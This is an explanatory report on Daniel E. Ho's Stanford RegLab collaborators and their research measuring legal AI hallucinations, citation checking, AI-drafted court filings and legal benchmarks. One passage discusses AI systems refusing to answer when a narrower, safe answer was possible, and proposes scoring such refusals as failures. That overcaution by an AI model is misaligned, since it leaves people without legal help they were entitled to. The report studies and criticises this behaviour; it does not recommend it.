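# Daniel E. Ho's students and collaborators in AI and law

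## Who worked with Ho, in what role, and where they are now

Daniel E. Ho is a professor at Stanford University who studies how government agencies work and how artificial intelligence affects law and public administration. He has a law degree and a doctorate. His profile at Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence (HAI) lists him as professor of law, professor of political science and, by courtesy, professor of computer science ("by courtesy" marks a secondary title for someone based mainly in another department). He is also an associate director of HAI. Law students, computer scientists and political scientists can therefore all work with him, under quite different arrangements.

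Ho is the founding director of the Regulation, Evaluation, and Governance Lab (RegLab), which is based at Stanford Law School and funded by philanthropy. Its engineers, data scientists, social scientists and lawyers work with public agencies to build prototypes of AI tools and test whether they work. Stanford Law School's *AI in Government and Governing AI* lists the Environmental Protection Agency, the Internal Revenue Service, the Department of Labor and Santa Clara County among the partners. The best-known case came in 2023, when the Internal Revenue Service overhauled how it selects tax returns for audit after RegLab researchers Hadi Elzayn and Evelyn Smith found racial disparities in the old method. According to Stanford RegLab, more recent projects include a tool to simplify enrolment for unemployment insurance in Colorado and Maryland, and an independent evaluation of AskCA, California's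 AI assistant for people looking for public services.

### Seven researchers and their ties to the lab

Not all seven researchers below can be called Ho's students. RegLab gives fellowships to people studying for degrees elsewhere, employs its own researchers, and keeps former members on as affiliates. Fellows work on the lab's projects, but a fellowship does not make Ho the supervisor of their degree. In a doctorate, a named adviser has that role.

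Lindsey Gailmard has the most direct tie to Ho. She studies how politicians manage the bureaucracy. After earning a doctorate in social science at the California Institute of Technology, she completed a postdoctoral research position with Ho, according to Stanford RegLab's page *Lindsey Gailmard*. She stayed on, and in November 2026 Stanford University's page *Lindsey Anne Gailmard* listed her as research program manager at RegLab.

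Neel Guha has worked with Ho for longer, but less closely. In his curriculum vitae, Guha (2026) dates his RegLab graduate fellowship from 2019, a year before he entered Stanford Law School and two years before he began a doctorate in computer science. His doctoral adviser was Christopher Ré, a Stanford computer scientist. Excluding book chapters, white papers and drafts, Guha has written ten papers with Ré and seven with Ho. Only one of these, LegalBench, a large test of legal reasoning in AI systems, has both as co-authors. Diego Zambrano, a Stanford law professor, co-authored three of Guha's four law review articles.

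Guha joined Columbia Law School as an associate professor on July 1, 2026, according to Columbia Law School's *Neel Guha*. The status of his doctorate is less clear. Stanford HAI's *Legal AI's Legibility Problem* (2026) described him in July as a recent PhD graduate, but Columbia Law School expected him to finish in September, and his CV posted at Columbia still lists the degree as "expected 2026".

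Peter Henderson also earned a joint law degree and doctorate in computer science at Stanford. A biography from that time, Copyright Society's *Peter Henderson*, lists him as a graduate student fellow at RegLab and an Open Philanthropy AI Fellow. He completed both degrees in 2023 and is now an assistant professor in Princeton's computer science department and School of Public and International Affairs, according to Princeton University's *Peter Henderson*. He remains a faculty affiliate of RegLab. No reliable page establishes who supervised his doctorate. Neither Princeton's page nor Stanford RegLab's *Peter Henderson* names an adviser, and his RegLab fellowship does not show that Ho supervised him.

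Matthew Dahl was studying for a law degree and a doctorate in political science at Yale when he spent the summer of 2023 at Stanford RegLab. There he studied "law-related hallucinations in large language models" (Stanford RegLab, *Matthew Dahl*), which are false statements about the law in AI-written text. *Large Legal Fictions* (2024), the study on that subject, lists him as a Yale researcher. He was still at Yale when he gave a seminar talk with the same title at New York University on March 31, 2025 (Dahl, 2025). No reliable page shows where he is at the end of 2026.

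Varun Magesh is listed second on that study, as a research fellow at RegLab. *Benchmarking Legal RAG* (2026) cites four papers he wrote with Ho, which makes him one of the lab's more frequent co-authors, but no reliable page shows his current position either. Faiz Surani's Stanford Law School page still listed him as a RegLab research fellow in November 2026, and his Lawfare page describes his work as that of a data scientist.

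Christie Lawrence is the only one of the seven known to have gone into legal practice. Before law school she worked for the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, a federal advisory body. She was a RegLab fellow while studying law at Stanford and public policy at Harvard, and finished both degrees in 2024. According to Kellogg Hansen's *Christie Lawrence*, she then clerked for a year for Judge Richard Taranto of the US Court of Appeals for the Federal Circuit and joined the firm as an associate in 2025. Stanford RegLab's *Christie Lawrence* lists her as a nonresident affiliate, but it still describes her as a second-year law student.

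| Researcher | Formal tie to Ho | Main joint work | Present post | Source for the post |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Peter Henderson | RegLab graduate fellow, now faculty affiliate; doctoral adviser not established | Pile of Law, a 256-gigabyte collection of legal text; LegalBench | Assistant professor, Princeton | Princeton University |
| Neel Guha | RegLab graduate fellow from 2019; doctoral adviser was Ré | LegalBench; an article on whether AI regulation can meet its own goals | Associate professor, Columbia Law School | Columbia Law School |
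| Faiz Surani | RegLab research fellow | STARA, an AI system for finding every provision of a given kind in a body of law; a 2025 test of commercial legal research tools | Research fellow, RegLab (November 2026) | Stanford Law School |
| Varun Magesh | RegLab research fellow in 2024 | *Large Legal Fictions*; the 2025 test of commercial tools | Not established | None |
| Matthew Dahl | RegLab summer fellow, 2023 | *Large Legal Fictions*; the 2025 test of commercial tools | Not established; at Yale in March 2025 | Dahl, for the Yale post |
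| Christie Lawrence | RegLab fellow as a law student, now nonresident affiliate | The article on AI regulation, with Guha | Associate, Kellogg Hansen (April 2026) | Kellogg Hansen |
| Lindsey Gailmard | Postdoc with Ho, then RegLab staff | The article on AI regulation; STARA; proposals for reporting harms from AI | Research program manager, RegLab (November 2026) | Stanford University |

Other recurring co-authors on these papers include Lucia Zheng, who co-led two papers about legal test sets with Guha; Mirac Suzgun, who worked on the hallucination studies; Julian Nyarko, a Stanford professor who co-led LegalBench; and Rishi Bommasani, who co-wrote the article on AI regulation.

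### How one could tell that Ho influenced anyone

The available evidence is of three kinds, which carry different weight: training, joint authorship, and later use of the work by people with no tie to the lab.

Training means that someone held a position in which Ho or his lab could shape the questions they asked and the methods they learned. Gailmard's postdoc is good evidence of this, and so is Dahl's summer at RegLab, because the lab describes the hallucination project as his work there. But a position shows only an opportunity to influence someone, and people arrive with interests of their own. Guha's papers from 2018 and 2019 are on machine learning and electric power systems. From 2020 onwards, with the fellowship under way, he was publishing with Ho and turning to law, but he also started law school that year, so the lab may not explain the change. He told Columbia Law School that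 his turn to law began even earlier, with an undergraduate course on civil rights law and then a lecture on algorithmic fairness at Carnegie Mellon, where he took his master's degree.

Joint authorship is the easiest evidence to collect, but it is weak evidence of who influenced whom. LegalBench has forty authors, and Guha's curriculum vitae puts an asterisk, the usual mark of equal contribution, beside four of them: Guha, Nyarko, Ho and Ré. The list does not show which of the four proposed the project or what the others learned from it. Influence can also run from student to professor. Guha had a master's degree in machine learning before he began his law degree, and he may well have taught his senior co-authors as much about building tests for AI systems as they taught him about law.

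Co-authors may also be reacting to the same outside event. *Large Legal Fictions* mentions the press attention after a Manhattan lawyer faced sanctions for using ChatGPT to produce fictional cases. Many researchers would have seen a research topic in that story even if they had never met Ho.

Later use is the best evidence that the work mattered to other people, but some uses are stronger evidence than others. A citation alone is the weakest kind. *Legal LLM Hallucination Should Be Evaluated as Failure of Legal Warrant* (2026), a paper with Canadian funding, cites both LegalBench and the 2025 test of commercial tools. Relying on a result to make an argument is stronger evidence. *Legal Reasoning Is Not Lawyering* (2026), for example, uses the error rates from *Large Legal Fictions* to help argue that AI advice is risky for people without a lawyer. The strongest evidence would be a court,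 company or agency changing what it does and giving the research as its reason.

*Who Checks the Citations?* (2026), on detecting false citations in court filings, comes from Henderson's group at Princeton. Because Henderson is still a RegLab affiliate, the paper is better evidence of what he brought from Stanford than of the lab's reach. *When Citations Mislead?* (2026) refers readers to the AI Law Tracker kept by Henderson's Polaris Lab. That is outside use of Henderson's work, and any credit to Ho is more indirect.

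The other is about how institutions describe their own people. Columbia Law School writes that the legal technology industry has "widely adopted" Guha's research on AI evaluation, without naming a company. Stanford University's Regulation, Evaluation, and Governance Lab (RegLab) says the later executive order on AI advanced recommendations the lab made in Senate testimony in May 2023. This may be true, but the order of events alone doesn't prove it, because other people were making recommendations to the same government in the same months.

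### Terms the studies rely on

A large language model (LLM) is an AI system trained to predict text, which lets it answer questions and draft documents. A tenant uses one when she asks ChatGPT whether her landlord can keep her deposit.

A legal hallucination is AI output that misstates the law. For example, the tenant's answer might rest on a court decision that does not exist, or on a real decision that went the other way. *Who Checks the Citations?* separates invented cases from mismatched case names, wrong page references, misquotations and misrepresentations of what a case held. The paper's best checking system reliably found invented cases and mismatched names but struggled with the rest. Researchers also define hallucination differently, so a hallucination rate means little without the definition used.

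A retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) system first searches a collection of documents, then writes its answer from what it found. For the tenant, it would look up her state's housing statutes and appellate decisions. It can still make errors at either step, such as retrieving a statute from the wrong state or misreading the right one.

A benchmark is a fixed set of questions with known answers, used to compare AI systems, such as two hundred questions on deposit law put to five products. Someone has to choose the questions and the scoring, and Guha described benchmarking to Stanford HAI as "a series of decisions about metrics, data, and methodological configurations".

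Ground truth is the set of answers that the scorer treats as correct, such as a lawyer's list of the false citations in a brief. A lawyer can look up whether a cited case exists, but two competent lawyers may disagree about whether it supports the sentence it is cited for, and when they do, the ground truth is open to argument.

The remaining three terms are scores, and one example illustrates them all. Suppose 10 of the 50 cases cited in a brief are false, and a checking tool flags 8 citations, 6 of which are false.

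- Precision is the share of flagged items that are really errors: 6 of 8, or 75%.
- Recall is the share of all the real errors that the tool found: 6 of 10, or 60%.
- The F1 score is the harmonic mean of the two: 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall), which here comes to 0.67.

The harmonic mean is closer to the lower of the two numbers than an ordinary average is, so it penalises a tool that does well on one score by sacrificing the other. A tool that flagged all 50 citations would have perfect recall and 20% precision. The ordinary average would be 60%, but the F1 score is 33%. F1 gives both kinds of mistake equal weight, although for a judge, missing a false case is probably much worse than having a clerk look up a real one unnecessarily.

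## Measuring how often legal AI invents the law

Researchers at RegLab and in Henderson's group at Princeton have published four studies that measure legal hallucination or the spread of AI through the courts. *Large Legal Fictions* reports the share of questions that chatbots got wrong, *Who Checks the Citations?* reports the share of citations that were false, and the newest study reports the share of lawsuits with signs of AI drafting. Because the studies measure different things, 58% in 2024 and 7% in 2026 do not show an eightfold improvement.

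### Chatbots answering from memory

Dahl, Magesh, Suzgun and Ho tested whether popular chatbots could correctly answer questions about court cases without looking anything up. Earlier evidence consisted mostly of anecdotes, such as ChatGPT inventing a dissent by Justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg in *Obergefell v. Hodges*, the Supreme Court's same-sex marriage case.

Dahl and colleagues distinguished three kinds of error. An answer can conflict with the user's prompt, as when a model misdescribes an opinion the user has pasted in. It can depart from the text the model was trained on. Or it can conflict with the facts, which here means the actual state of the law. They measured only the third kind, reasoning that a lawyer may welcome a novel argument that appears nowhere in the training text but has no use for a misstatement of binding precedent. They also pointed out that avoiding one kind of error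 can cause another, because a model that stays faithful to a question containing a legal error will get the law wrong.

The researchers drew random cases from all three levels of the federal courts and wrote fourteen kinds of question about them. They put the questions to OpenAI's ChatGPT 3.5 and ChatGPT 4, Google's PaLM 2 and Meta's Llama 2. The easiest questions were whether a case existed, which court decided it and who wrote the opinion. For harder ones, a model had to say whether the court affirmed or reversed, or supply a quotation. For the hardest, it had to say whether two cases agreed, or what a case held.

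For nine of the fourteen tasks, the researchers could check answers against data about the cases. They had no such data for the other five, including the question about a case's central holding, so they looked for contradictions between a model's answers to the same question. A chatbot normally chooses its words partly at random, and when it lacks the correct answer, it will often make up a different one each time. Two contradictory answers cannot both be true, so at least one is a hallucination. But a model can also repeat the same mistake, so the method gives only a minimum hallucination rate. It also does not show which of the two contradictory answers is false.

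ChatGPT 4 hallucinated 58% of the time and Llama 2 88%. The first preprint, from January 2024, did not include ChatGPT 4, so its rates ranged from 69% for ChatGPT 3.5 to 88% for Llama 2.

These rates are out of date, because all four models are obsolete and *Legal Reasoning Is Not Lawyering* says that models have improved "by leaps and bounds" since. Even in 2024 the test was unusual, because lawyers rarely need facts about a randomly chosen district court case, and a sensible lawyer would look them up. Some of the patterns may still hold for newer models. The models did better on newer and better-known cases, their confidence was a poor guide to their accuracy, and they often accepted false premises in questions, such as a dissent that the judge never wrote.

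### Research tools that search first

Legal publishers offered RAG as the remedy, and some marketed their tools as free of hallucinations. Magesh, Surani, Dahl, Suzgun, Manning and Ho tested that claim in *Hallucination-Free?*, published as a preprint in 2024 and in a journal in 2025. They asked commercial products 202 questions. Some were ordinary legal research questions, and others concerned a particular place or date, contained a false premise or asked for a simple fact. They preregistered the study, filing their plan publicly before collecting the results, which made it harder to drop questions or change the scoring afterwards.

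The researchers scored each answer by hand for correctness, meaning whether it stated the law accurately, and for grounding, meaning whether the sources it cited supported what it said. They counted an answer as a hallucination if it was incorrect or if it cited a source that did not support it, so a true statement with an irrelevant case attached would count. They did not count refusals to answer as hallucinations.

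Lexis+ AI, from LexisNexis, and Ask Practical Law AI, from Thomson Reuters, each hallucinated on about 17% of the questions. Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research, also from Thomson Reuters, hallucinated on about 33%, and GPT-4, without a legal database, on 43%. A tool can have a low hallucination rate because it leaves many answers incomplete. Lexis+ AI answered 65% of the questions accurately, while Ask Practical Law AI gave incomplete answers to more than 60%.

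*Commit or Abstain?* (2026), a paper on missing legal authority, compares the 17% to 33% range for commercial tools with the figure of at least 58% for general-purpose models. The two figures come from different questions, so the comparison overstates the commercial tools' advantage, and GPT-4's 43% is the fairer baseline.

Thomson Reuters disputed the first version of the study, which had tested only one of its products, Ask Practical Law AI. The company said this tool, which draws on its practice guides, was the wrong one for questions about case law. That was a fair point, but the researchers replied that they had asked for access to AI-Assisted Research and the company had turned them down. Thomson Reuters then gave them access, and they added the product in a revised version of the study. It hallucinated about twice as often as Ask Practical Law AI.

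The main weakness is the choice of questions. The researchers included many that they expected to be hard, and nobody knows how closely the mix resembles what lawyers ask in practice. The rates are also for the 2024 versions of the products, which vendors change often.

A more recent study from Luxembourg, *How Much Do Legal RAG Systems Still Hallucinate?* (Das, Abualhaija and Bianculli, 2026), tested eight systems built for research rather than commercial use. The systems combined each of two search methods with each of four language models, including GPT-4 and GPT-5. The researchers asked them 317 questions, about half on the EU's data protection law, in English, and the rest on a national civil code, in French. They split each answer into separate factual claims and counted the answer as hallucinated if the evidence contradicted or failed to support even one claim.

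By that measure, the systems hallucinated in between 8.3% and 48.3% of answers. Most of the faulty answers contained a single bad claim. GPT-5 with keyword search made errors in 20.1% of its answers on data protection but in only 1.5% of its claims, because its answers averaged about 18 claims each. Both figures are correct, so a vendor could quote the lower one and a critic the higher one.

The 8.3% rate, for the same GPT-5 system on the civil code, should be treated with caution. Das and colleagues also report a strict rate, which counts only claims that the evidence contradicts. The ordinary rate also counts unsupported claims, so the strict rate should never exceed it, yet here the strict rate is 16.6%. The strict rate is higher than the ordinary rate in five of the sixteen pairings of system and legal source, so either the figures or the stated definitions are wrong.

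A second reason for doubt is that when an outside legal expert wrote 142 new questions, this system's rate on the civil code rose to 33.8%, the same as a system using a small Llama model. The authors conclude that their main trends hold up, and the GPT systems do broadly stay ahead, but this system did not keep its best score on the new questions. False premises again caused errors. One question asked how EU law requires companies to submit their assessments to a public registry, and many systems answered as if this requirement existed, which it does not.

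### False citations in drafted documents

A wrong answer from a research tool does limited harm if the lawyer checks it, but unchecked errors reach the courts. In *Who Checks the Citations?*, Patty Liu, Dominik Stammbach and Henderson tested the common prediction that this problem would fade as models improved. They gave eight generations of ChatGPT, from GPT-3.5 to GPT-5.1, 92 prompts to draft documents like those in which judges had found false citations. The models produced more than 8,000 citations to cases.

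The researchers looked up every citation in CourtListener, a free database of US court opinions, and in Westlaw. They counted a citation as hallucinated if no such case existed or the reference led to a different case from the one named. For instance, one model cited *In re Grand Jury Subpoenas* with a volume and page number that belong to *Malcolm v. National Gypsum Co.* This method would miss a real case cited for something that isn't in the opinion, so the rates are minimums.

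About 25% of citations from the early GPT-3.5 models were false. The rate fell to 1.23% with the GPT-4o models of mid-2024, then rose to 6.57% with GPT-5.1. The estimated probability of a difference this large arising by chance is about one in a thousand. If errors were independent, a brief with fifteen citations would have a 17% chance of containing at least one false citation at the 1.23% rate and a 64% chance at the 6.57% rate.

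Part of the increase may come from newer models citing more cases per document, and more obscure ones. GPT-3.5 mostly cited landmark cases, with a median of more than 500 later citations each, while the median for one GPT-4o model was 105. Obscure cases may suit an argument better, but they are harder for a model to recall correctly and harder for people to check.

Each of the eight models was once the default in the free version of ChatGPT. That makes them a sensible choice for studying pro se litigants, people who go to court without a lawyer, but the results are less informative about the models a large law firm would use. The series also ends in late 2025, so it cannot show how the best models of late 2026 perform.

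Counts of court cases cannot show how often legal AI invents the law. According to *Commit or Abstain?*, one public tracker has recorded AI hallucinations in 2,203 court matters, 1,264 of them from 2026. Such a count would rise if models got worse, but also if more people used them or judges grew more suspicious.

### Can AI catch the errors?

The Princeton researchers then asked whether AI could do the checking. Their benchmark, LePhantomCite, has 1,300 short excerpts. A thousand come from federal appeal briefs that lawyers filed between 2012 and 2021, before ChatGPT. The researchers planted the paper's five kinds of error in half of these, so they knew where the errors were. A planted misquotation changed only a word or two.

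Convincing misstatements of a holding are hard to fabricate, so the other 300 excerpts reuse chatbot answers from *Large Legal Fictions*. These came from the central-holding task, where the original labels were based on whether the model contradicted itself. The Princeton team checked all 300 against Westlaw, corrected labels where necessary, and confirmed that 42 answers were not hallucinations, though this is not the number of labels the Stanford team got wrong. The need for corrections shows that self-contradiction, while it may be good evidence of a model's overall error rate, is a poor guide to whether a particular answer is false.

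The researchers ran most of the models in two ways. In one, the model read the excerpt and gave its verdict. In the other, it worked as an agent that could search legal databases and the web for up to 30 steps. They also tested Claude Code, a commercial agent from Anthropic. The paper's June 2026 version, which replaced different figures in a May draft, gives these results:

| System | Precision | Recall | F1 |
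|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, no search | 36.9% | 58.2% | 45.2% |
| GPT-5 as an agent | 40.8% | 84.4% | 55.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash as an agent | 16.9% | 66.9% | 27.0% |
| Claude Code with Opus 4.8 | 76.1% | 62.8% | 68.8% |

The abstract gives only recall and F1 for the GPT-5 agent, but a reader can work out the precision from them. Rearranging the F1 formula, with P for precision and R for recall, gives:

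P = F1 × R ÷ (2R − F1) = 0.550 × 0.844 ÷ (1.688 − 0.550) ≈ 0.408

The result matches the 40.8% in the table and changes the impression the abstract gives. The agent finds most of the errors, but about six in ten of its warnings are false alarms. Claude Code raises far fewer false alarms but misses more errors.

Some of the false alarms come from gaps in free legal data. The test excerpts included 132 genuine citations that a CourtListener lookup could not find. Gemini wrongly flagged 65.9% of them, apparently treating a missing record as proof that the citation was invented. GPT-5 flagged 25.0%, because it often then searched elsewhere.

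Missing data also limits what a checker can find. Princeton CITP's *Can AI reduce burdens on courts by automatically verifying citations?* explains that a lookup is enough to expose an invented case or a mismatched name, but finding the other errors requires the text of the opinion. GPT-5 caught 95.2% of altered quotations and 83.2% of misstated holdings, but only 52.8% of wrong page references. Official page numbers are often available only in Westlaw and LexisNexis, which people without lawyers rarely subscribe to.

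Planting the errors gives the test a clear answer key but also makes it artificial. Half of the brief excerpts contain an error, which is probably far more than in real filings. Where errors are rarer, the same checker would raise more false alarms for each real error it found. The excerpts are also short, with a median of two citations, while the longest brief the team collected had more than 1,000. The agent also found more than ten citation mistakes in the original briefs, which lawyers had made without using AI.

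### AI-drafted complaints in state courts

In *Detection Objection* (November 2026), researchers from RegLab and HAI estimated how many people now use AI to help draft complaints, the documents that open a lawsuit. They treated false law as proof that a text came from AI. Ho is a co-author, according to Focal News' *Stanford Study Finds AI Use in Bay Area Civil Lawsuits Surged* (2026). Stanford HAI's *AI Might Be Flooding State Court Houses* credits the two institutions without listing individuals, so the study is better evidence of the lab's interests than of what any former student learned there.

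AI detectors score a text by how closely it resembles machine writing. Legal documents are hard to classify because their narrow vocabulary and boilerplate give a detector less evidence, and because the makers of commercial detectors may not have trained them on legal writing. The researchers found that one detector flagged anywhere from 10% to 98% of the same 2026 complaints from Santa Clara County, depending on its settings, so a percentage from an uncalibrated detector is close to meaningless here. The range could be that wide if most documents had similar scores, since a small change in the cut-off would then reclassify nearly all of them.

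To calibrate a detector, the researchers needed filings that they knew involved AI. They took them from a database kept by the legal researcher Damien Charlotin, who records cases in which judges accuse or admonish parties for citing fictitious authorities. Focal News reports that they used nearly 1,000 filings. These filings and a set of comparison documents form a benchmark called PhantomDocket. Fictitious citations are good but not perfect evidence of AI use, since they occasionally reached courts before language models existed, including one from 2009 that Liu and colleagues cite.

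The team calibrates the detector's scores with a method called ScoreMix, because a raw score does not show whether a complaint is typical of AI drafting or just of lawyers. ScoreMix compares the scores of new complaints with those of two groups, the hallucinated filings and filings from before ChatGPT, and estimates how many of the new complaints look more like the hallucinated group.

By this measure, the share of examined Santa Clara complaints showing signs of AI drafting rose from near zero in 2022 to more than a third in 2026. KQED's *AI Is Drafting More Bay Area Lawsuits, Especially for People Without Lawyers* (2026) reports a similar share for San Francisco and notes that the figures exclude debt collection cases, so they are not a share of all lawsuits. Focal News reports that among Santa Clara complaints from people without lawyers, the share rose from 19% in 2024 to 72% in 2026,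 compared with about a third of complaints filed by attorneys.

The weak point is that the known AI filings came from people who did not check their citations and got caught. Someone who uses AI carefully and rewrites the result may leave fewer traces, in which case the true share is higher. Stanford HAI calls the estimates conservative.

A broader objection applies to any research that uses AI detectors. Georgetown Law's *A Response to Access to Justice in the Age of AI*, which criticises an earlier study of federal courts, cites research in which detectors disproportionately flagged the work of non-native English speakers, and a test in which paraphrasing cut a detector's accuracy from 70.3% to 4.6%. Calibrating on court filings removes neither problem. But bias against non-native speakers would also have inflated the 2022 figure, which was near zero, so it is unlikely to explain much of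 the rise. Paraphrasing would make the estimate too low.

### When the cited source is real

Ho told reporters that he also worries about AI producing an argument "that really shouldn't be relied upon" even when it invents no case. *Legal LLM Hallucination Should Be Evaluated as Failure of Legal Warrant* (Taranukhin and Shwartz, 2026) focuses its critique of existing measures on that kind of failure. For example, someone might lose a federal case against the Department of Veterans Affairs and ask an AI system whether they have 30 days to appeal. The system says yes and cites a real federal rule that sets a 30-day limit, but the rule's next paragraph allows 60 days when a federal agency is a party. A person who trusted the answer might give up on day 31, with about a month left to appeal.

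Taranukhin and Shwartz would therefore check more than whether a source exists and is relevant. For each claim that could affect what a user does, they ask whether the source supports the claim, applies to the user's facts and jurisdiction, is still current, and has the authority that the answer gives it. For example, a dissent or an agency's FAQ page does not have the authority of a binding statute.

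The criticism applies most strongly to the Princeton count of ChatGPT's false citations, which would not flag the 30-day answer. It applies less strongly to *Hallucination-Free?*, whose scorers would have marked the answer incorrect. The two authors cite that study in support of their case but are stricter about refusals. Under their scheme, a system that declines to answer also fails if it could safely have given a narrower answer, such as explaining that the deadline depends on who the other party is.

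Their own evidence is thin so far. They wrote 18 sample answers to six questions by hand and labelled the 42 claim-source pairs in them. This shows that their scheme can separate these errors, but not how often real systems make them. They accept that the scheme would matter less if it rarely changed how systems are ranked or how their faults are diagnosed. A first proper test, with 250 questions, would take an estimated 125 to 250 hours of expert time.

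## Building tests and tools for legal AI

In 2021, Lucia Zheng, Guha, Henderson, Ho and a colleague released CaseHOLD, a set of more than 53,000 multiple-choice questions in which a model must pick the legal holding that fits a passage from a court opinion. Henderson and others released Pile of Law, a collection of raw legal text for training models, in 2022.

### LegalBench

Older language models had to train on thousands of labelled examples before they could attempt a legal task, and lawyers are expensive to hire as labellers. LLMs can attempt a new task after seeing a handful of examples in the prompt, so a lawyer can now write a usable test in a reasonable amount of time. Guha, Nyarko and colleagues used this ability to build *LegalBench* (2023). In August 2022 they published a call asking legal professionals for tests of any skill they found useful or interesting. They checked the submissions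 for legal accuracy and made the contributors co-authors. They also reworked existing datasets and used unreleased ones that legal scholars had coded by hand for earlier projects. *LegalBench* has 162 tasks from 36 sources, with at least 50 questions per task.

American law students learn to work through a problem in four steps: spot the issue, recall the rule, apply it to the facts and reach a conclusion. LegalBench has a type of task for each step and two more types for skills outside this sequence.

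| Type of reasoning | What the model has to do | Tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Issue-spotting | Decide whether some facts raise a given legal question | 17 |
| Rule-recall | State a rule, or answer a question about it, from memory | 5 |
| Rule-conclusion | Give the outcome when a stated rule meets a set of facts | 12 |
| Rule-application | Explain how the rule leads to that outcome | The same 12 |
| Interpretation | Work out what a contract, policy or statute provides | 118 |
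| Rhetorical understanding | Identify the role of a passage in a legal argument | 10 |

One of the twelve rule-conclusion tasks is to determine which body of law governs a contract. The Uniform Commercial Code (UCC) covers sales of goods, meaning movable physical things, while the common law covers contracts for services and real estate. The prompt states this rule, then describes a deal in which Alice sells Bob her bike for $50. The answer is the UCC, because a bike is a movable thing.

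For rule-conclusion, the scorer checks only whether the model chose the UCC, so a model that guessed would be right half the time. For rule-application, the model must also explain its answer, and the researchers use a written guide to grade whether the explanation is correct and whether it contains any analysis. A correct explanation doesn't misstate the rule, the facts or the outcome, and makes no errors in logic or arithmetic. An answer that repeats the facts and the rule and then names the UCC is correct, but it has no analysis unless it points out that a bike counts as goods.

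An average score across LegalBench's 162 tasks mostly reflects how well a model classifies clauses in contracts and similar documents, because nearly three-quarters of the tasks are interpretation and 112 are yes/no questions. The tasks use short texts, are mostly about American law and include only questions with undisputed answers. They also test each step of legal reasoning separately, so no task requires a model to find the issue in a client's story and reason from it to a conclusion, as a law exam would.

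LegalBench has clearly become known beyond Stanford. Its contributors came from Stanford, Chicago, Toronto, Georgetown and several companies, and other researchers have since borrowed its name for LegalBench-RAG, a test of retrieval systems. *Legal Reasoning Is Not Lawyering*, by Andrew Lou and David Shin of Yale Law School, treats LegalBench as one of the field's standard tests and describes scores on such tests as rising with each new frontier model. Because LegalBench is public and was designed for the models of 2023, it probably does little to distinguish the best models of late 2026, but it may still be useful for comparing small, cheap ones.

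### Finding the rule in the first place

A lawyer usually has to find the legal rule that applies to a question. *A Reasoning-Focused Legal Retrieval Benchmark* (2025), by Zheng, Guha, Henderson, Ho and others, tests how well AI systems do this, using bar exam questions and questions about housing statutes.

Search engines traditionally look for documents that share words with the query. That works badly when a client describes events in everyday terms and the law uses legal categories. For example, a tenant might write that her landlord changed the locks while she was at work. The governing statute might forbid a lessor to "exclude a lessee without judicial process", which has almost no words in common with her question. A system has to identify this as an eviction without a court order before it can find the relevant law. The researchers found that legal retrieval was still difficult for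 existing systems. This helps explain why the commercial tools in *Hallucination-Free?* could search a large legal database and still get the law wrong.

### Who should build the tests, and who should pay

By 2026 Guha, Ho and their co-authors were publicly criticizing the kind of benchmark they had been building. *There is no free benchmark*, which Guha, Zhang and colleagues published in July 2026, argues that legal AI lacks "legibility", meaning public information about how well commonly used products perform. It argues that many existing legal benchmarks, including CaseHOLD and the retrieval benchmark, do not resemble real legal work, and it cites LegalBench as a narrow test of a model's reasoning in isolation. In 2023 the LegalBench team had suggested that lawyers could use its scores to choose a model for their own work.

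Their argument starts from the choices that go into any benchmark: which task and questions to use, how to run the systems, what to measure, which products to include and how much to publish. Each choice can change the result. Thomson Reuters answered the 33% hallucination rate in *Hallucination-Free?* by saying it had measured an error rate of about 10% in internal tests. Both figures could be right if the questions differed, but the company did not publish its questions, so outsiders can't tell.

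Another company, Paxton AI, advertised accuracy above 94% on what it called the "Stanford Hallucination Benchmark". The test came from the 2021 CaseHOLD paper and involved identifying whether one case had explicitly overruled another. It is so easy that even a program ignoring word order gets almost everything right. LegalBench also has an overruling task, so it is worth checking which tasks any high LegalBench score is based on.

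Guha and colleagues then go through the institutions that might run better tests and find a problem with each:

- Vendors have money and expertise, but they want to sell products and can choose questions that suit them.
- Law firms know how lawyers use the tools, but a firm that finds a better product gains an edge over its rivals by keeping quiet.
- Academics are more independent, but they are short of money and often cannot get access to the products. Journals also reward a new benchmark more than the dull work of rerunning an old one, and usually expect researchers to publish the questions, which can then end up in a model's training data.
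- Public bodies have a mandate to serve everyone, but most lack the technical staff.

AI is also unusually expensive to test on law. The right answer to a question about eviction can differ between counties and change from year to year, whereas a chest X-ray that shows pneumonia shows it wherever the patient lives. Trained lawyers usually have to mark the answers by hand.

The authors therefore propose a different arrangement for each level of funding. With a large budget, one independent body would run all the tests and keep its questions private, as the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a federal agency, does when it tests face recognition software. With about a tenth of that budget, a coordinator could bring vendors, law firms, academics and regulators together in a consortium, although the firms would probably push for tests of the tools they use and might want to see the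 results first. With about a hundredth of the large budget, a funder should pay for a few narrow studies, starting with tools for people who cannot afford a lawyer.

The article's diagnosis is more persuasive than its plan. It gives no dollar figure for any of the three budgets, so a foundation could not tell which one it can afford. The authors also have interests of their own. Guha has consulted for the legal AI company Casetext, Manning advises language model companies, and the cheapest option would send grants to academics like them. They disclose the company ties and are blunt about the failings of academic benchmarks.

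### Reasoning is only part of lawyering

Lou and Shin's more basic objection is that someone with legal training prepares each benchmark question before a model sees it, removing the irrelevant facts, putting the rest in order and stating the legal question. People without lawyers have to do this for themselves, and according to research Lou and Shin cite, about three-quarters of the twenty million civil cases filed in state courts each year involve at least one such person. *Legal Reasoning Is Not Lawyering* therefore treats benchmark scores as an upper bound. If models improve mainly for users who can write a good legal question, better AI could widen the gap between people with lawyers and people without.

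Their own experiment is too small to show how large that gap is. They gave three small OpenAI models 100 multiple-choice questions from LEXam, a benchmark based on law school exams. They added typos to some versions of the questions and irrelevant sentences about beautiful scenery to others. Accuracy generally fell, and the ranking of the models changed. But a score based on 100 questions has a margin of error of up to about ten percentage points, so some of the changes in ranking may be due to chance. The edits to the questions were also unrealistic, because real litigants don't make a typo every second word, and their irrelevant details are about their case.

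The objection also overstates how tidy existing tests are. Sixteen of LegalBench's issue-spotting tasks use posts from Reddit's legal advice forum, although Lou and Shin write that every legal benchmark they know of, including LegalBench, uses questions that lawyers have prepared. The writer of one sample post can't say why they receive social services ("idk why, this is just how my life turned out"). But part of the objection still holds, and it is important. Even in those tasks, the prompt asks a yes/no question about a named area of law, so the model never has to work out what the person needs or which missing fact to ask about.

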